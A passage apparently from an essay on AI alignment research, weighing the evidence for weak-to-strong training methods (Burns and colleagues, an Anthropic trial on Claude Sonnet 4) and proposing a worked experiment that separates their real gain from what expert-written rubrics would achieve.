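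Results on production models would be stronger evidence. In Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Burns and colleagues described their methods as "proofs-of-concept" and did not recommend deploying them. One of the paper's authors told Demski in or before 2025 that they were no longer working on the idea because it was unreliable. But two others, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, later took part in Anthropic's automated project. Developers don't publish everything about their training methods, so they may be using weak-to-strong methods more widely than these reports suggest.

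The most informative result would be a gain over the method developers would otherwise have used, on tasks without checkable outcomes. Researchers could train one copy of a base model with a weak-to-strong method and another with the best ordinary method, such as expert-written rubrics, at the same cost. They could then test how often each copy picks the better of two research proposals whose value becomes clear only later. Suppose the base model picks correctly 55% of the time, the copy trained with rubrics 67% and the weak-to-strong copy 70%. The weak-to-strong method has improved the model by 15 percentage points, but only 3 of them count as acceleration, because developers could have gained the other 12 with rubrics.
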